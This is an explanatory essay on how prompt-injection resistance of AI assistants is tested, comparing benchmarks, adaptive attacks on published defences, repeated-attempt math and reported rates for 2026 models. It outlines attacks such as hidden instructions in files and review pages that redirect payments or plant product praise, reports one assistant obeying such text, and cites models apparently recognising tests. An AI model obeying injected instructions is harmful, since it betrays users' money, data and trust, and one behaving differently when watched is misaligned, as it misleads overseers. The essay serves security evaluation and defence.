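An assistant can resist nearly all prompt injections in one test and often fail in another. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, attackers given 15 attempts at Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 1.0% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In a coding test in the same card, 56.87% of all attempts succeeded. The two tests used different attacks and tasks and counted success differently, so neither figure means much without those details.

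### What a test has to specify

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker may see everything inside the model, only its answers and the probabilities behind them, or only the answers. A seller who plants a line on a web page may not even see the answers that shoppers get, but can test the line by asking the assistant about the page.

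Testers have to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as harm. Making a model print a keyword is easier to count than making it leak a file, but much less serious. Tests of biased advice also need a baseline showing what the assistant recommends without the injection, because it might have recommended the same product anyway.

Tests also need to measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes, because an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%. The strictest detectors in Russinovich's tests were therefore less impressive than their attack success rates suggest.

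Some widely reported figures don't come from attacks. The review behind Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) scored 100 agents on their exposure to attackers, the damage they could do and the controls around them. The article's headline says that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document, but the 11% are the agents with both high exposure and strong defences. An agent with little exposure would be excluded without having failed anything.

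### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the most common benchmark for agents that use tools. Each attack pairs one of its 97 ordinary tasks with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the tester adds a line to the file requesting a transfer to someone else. Software then checks which payments went through in the simulated bank account.

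The benchmark measures the share of tasks completed with no attack, the share completed during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model is good at resisting attacks. In Russinovich's tests, the smallest undefended model carried out the fewest attacks, perhaps because it was also the worst at using the tools.

AgentDojo's standard attacks have been public since 2024, so developers can train models to resist them, deliberately or not. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 for prompt injection use newer attacks. The standard attacks can still show that a defence fails, but blocking them is weak evidence that a defence works.

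### When the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

One of the 12 defences was spotlighting, which marks outside text. Another repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on that request. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also beat both in an online competition with more than 500 participants, producing 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the other method.

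A real attacker designs an attack after seeing the defence, which its developer built with knowledge of only older attacks. Nasr and colleagues therefore want testers to assume that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. By their standard, a defence that fails against any one adaptive attack is not robust.

That is the right standard for a claim of security, but it doesn't account for how much harder a defence makes attacks. A seller of cheap kettles might give up on an attack that takes a day of computing, while a spy would not. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. They warn against using their figures to rank the defences because the tests varied.

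### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a better defence cuts p to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%.

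Real attempts are rarely independent. If some situations are much easier to attack than others, the formula gives too high a figure. Suppose an attack works half the time in 2% of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 2% of situations.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100.

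The formula underestimates the chance of success when the attacker learns from failures. If p starts at 1% and doubles after the first 50 attempts, the chance of success over 100 attempts is 78% rather than 63%. But a company may notice the failed attempts and block further ones.

An attacker can also target many people. Anthropic gives the example of sending the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker can expect about ten victims on average, even if the attempts are not independent. But if every recipient uses the same model, the result may be closer to the email working on all of them or none.

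### Results for models released in 2026

Gray Swan built its current benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking data or moving money. Anthropic also reports its own browser test and tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through training.

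The table combines these results with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat. The added safeguards in the last column are mostly probes, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | With added safeguards |
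|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 4.8% | Not given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, older Shade attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
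| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer by its screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% | Not given |
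| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's direct attacks | Average over attempts | 0.05% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI had moved to GPT-6 models by September.

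#### Why the rows do not form a ranking

Some success rates measure how often individual attempts succeed, and others measure how often an attacker succeeds at least once over several attempts. With safeguards on, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its coding attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure is more relevant to a company worried about one determined attacker. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over attempts, so it is not comparable with Gemini's 9.2% over 15 attempts.

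The attacker's skill matters at least as much as the model. The older Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%, on the same 40 scenarios with the same number of attempts. Gray Swan had trained the stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the test scenarios themselves. Few real attackers would have that last advantage, and Anthropic describes the result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

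A benchmark can change between releases. In July 2026 The Decoder reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists rates of 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models. The most likely reason for the increase is that the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, although Gray Swan had also begun testing with more of Anthropic's ordinary safety filters turned on.

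Comparisons between companies on this benchmark are fairer, but still imperfect. Most models from other developers scored 24–53% over 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection safeguards, while rival models may have had theirs, so the true gap could be wider. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not attacked, because attackers tailor their text to the models they target. The scores therefore measure how well attacks written for other models carry over, and someone working directly against Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

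#### A safeguard that made injection easier

Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 in coding came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a filter that sends requests resembling hacking to the older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 received about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 resisted the injection in all 2,826 requests it answered itself.

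Those requests may have been easier, because the filter had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking. Still, a safeguard against misuse evidently made the product more vulnerable to injection. Users get the combination of models, so the combined figure matters more to them than Fable 5.1's perfect record.

#### Automated and human attackers

Automated attacks may now match or beat expert human attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models, found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition on indirect injection, compared with 13% for human testers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had written that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks.

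GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 0.05% of the time. OpenAI built both GPT-Red and the model it attacked, so an attacker built by someone else might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. TechRepublic also points out that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 (Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards), the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%.

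These audits were not injection tests, and Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse. But injection tests often put odd-looking text in an artificial mailbox, which could make a model suspect a test. If that suspicion makes it more careful, its score will overstate its resistance to an ordinary-looking email from a real attacker.

### The missing tests of biased advice

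Nearly all of these tests count how often attackers hijack an assistant's actions. Gray Swan's benchmark covers data theft, destruction, compromised systems and unwanted payments, so an assistant could have a 0% attack success rate on it and still recommend a product because of instructions injected into a web page.

One reason is probably that small biases take many runs to measure. Suppose an injection raises the rate at which an assistant recommends a kettle from 30% to 35%. That increase would be valuable to a seller with thousands of potential customers, but to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,400 runs with the injection and another 1,400 without it.

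Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* (June 2026) avoided this problem by asking for something that no honest answer would contain. The testers invented a pair of earbuds and wrote a fake review page for each of 12 consumer assistants. Hidden text on each page told the assistant to call the earbuds the best available and to end its answer with a unique code. The testers then gave each assistant the link to its page and asked what a buyer should know.

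Server logs showed that nine assistants fetched the page. Only Mistral's assistant followed the hidden instruction, adding the praise and the code to an otherwise reasonable summary. Claude, Grok and Kimi pointed out the instruction.

One success in nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 48%, and nearly all the assistants had just one run. The wording of the hidden text was also deliberately obvious. Mistral's assistant produced the code, which proves that it obeyed. The other assistants may still have been affected, since hidden praise could make an answer slightly warmer without producing a code. Detecting that effect would have required a second set of pages without the hidden text.

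The page also contained a visible, unsupported claim that the battery failed after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated it, and four, including Gemini, presented it as fact. Search Engine World considers this the bigger everyday problem for brands. Its small test is consistent with FORGE, in which false pages without any instructions misled every model. A low score for obeying injections is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone can bias an assistant's advice.

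### Whether injection can be solved

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). David C of the NCSC doesn't expect a complete fix, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. On this view, developers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

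The opposing case is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. On the same version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate over 15 attempts dropped from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. On an earlier version, it dropped from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), said this result excited him more than any of Opus 5's other scores and called the model very hard to inject. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

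Lower attack success rates help most against careless or opportunistic attackers. If a malicious email is sent to a thousand assistants and its success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of victims falls from ten to one. Attackers who need many victims to make a profit may then give up.

But the stronger Shade attacker later beat Opus 5 in 90.93% of coding attempts, or 18.21% with probes. The model's earlier scores were accurate for the attacks in those tests, but a better attacker changed the result within months. No attack succeeded in Fable 5.1's 110 browser scenarios with all safeguards on, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, up to about 3% of situations could still be vulnerable. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed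 failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability.

The falling rates are therefore consistent with the view that injection can only be managed, though they show that management is working better than Schneier's remark might suggest. The claim that injection can never be eliminated is strongest for a model whose next action can depend on anything it reads, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a successful one. The claim is too strong for a system like CaMeL, whose design prevents injected text from adding actions but not from biasing advice.
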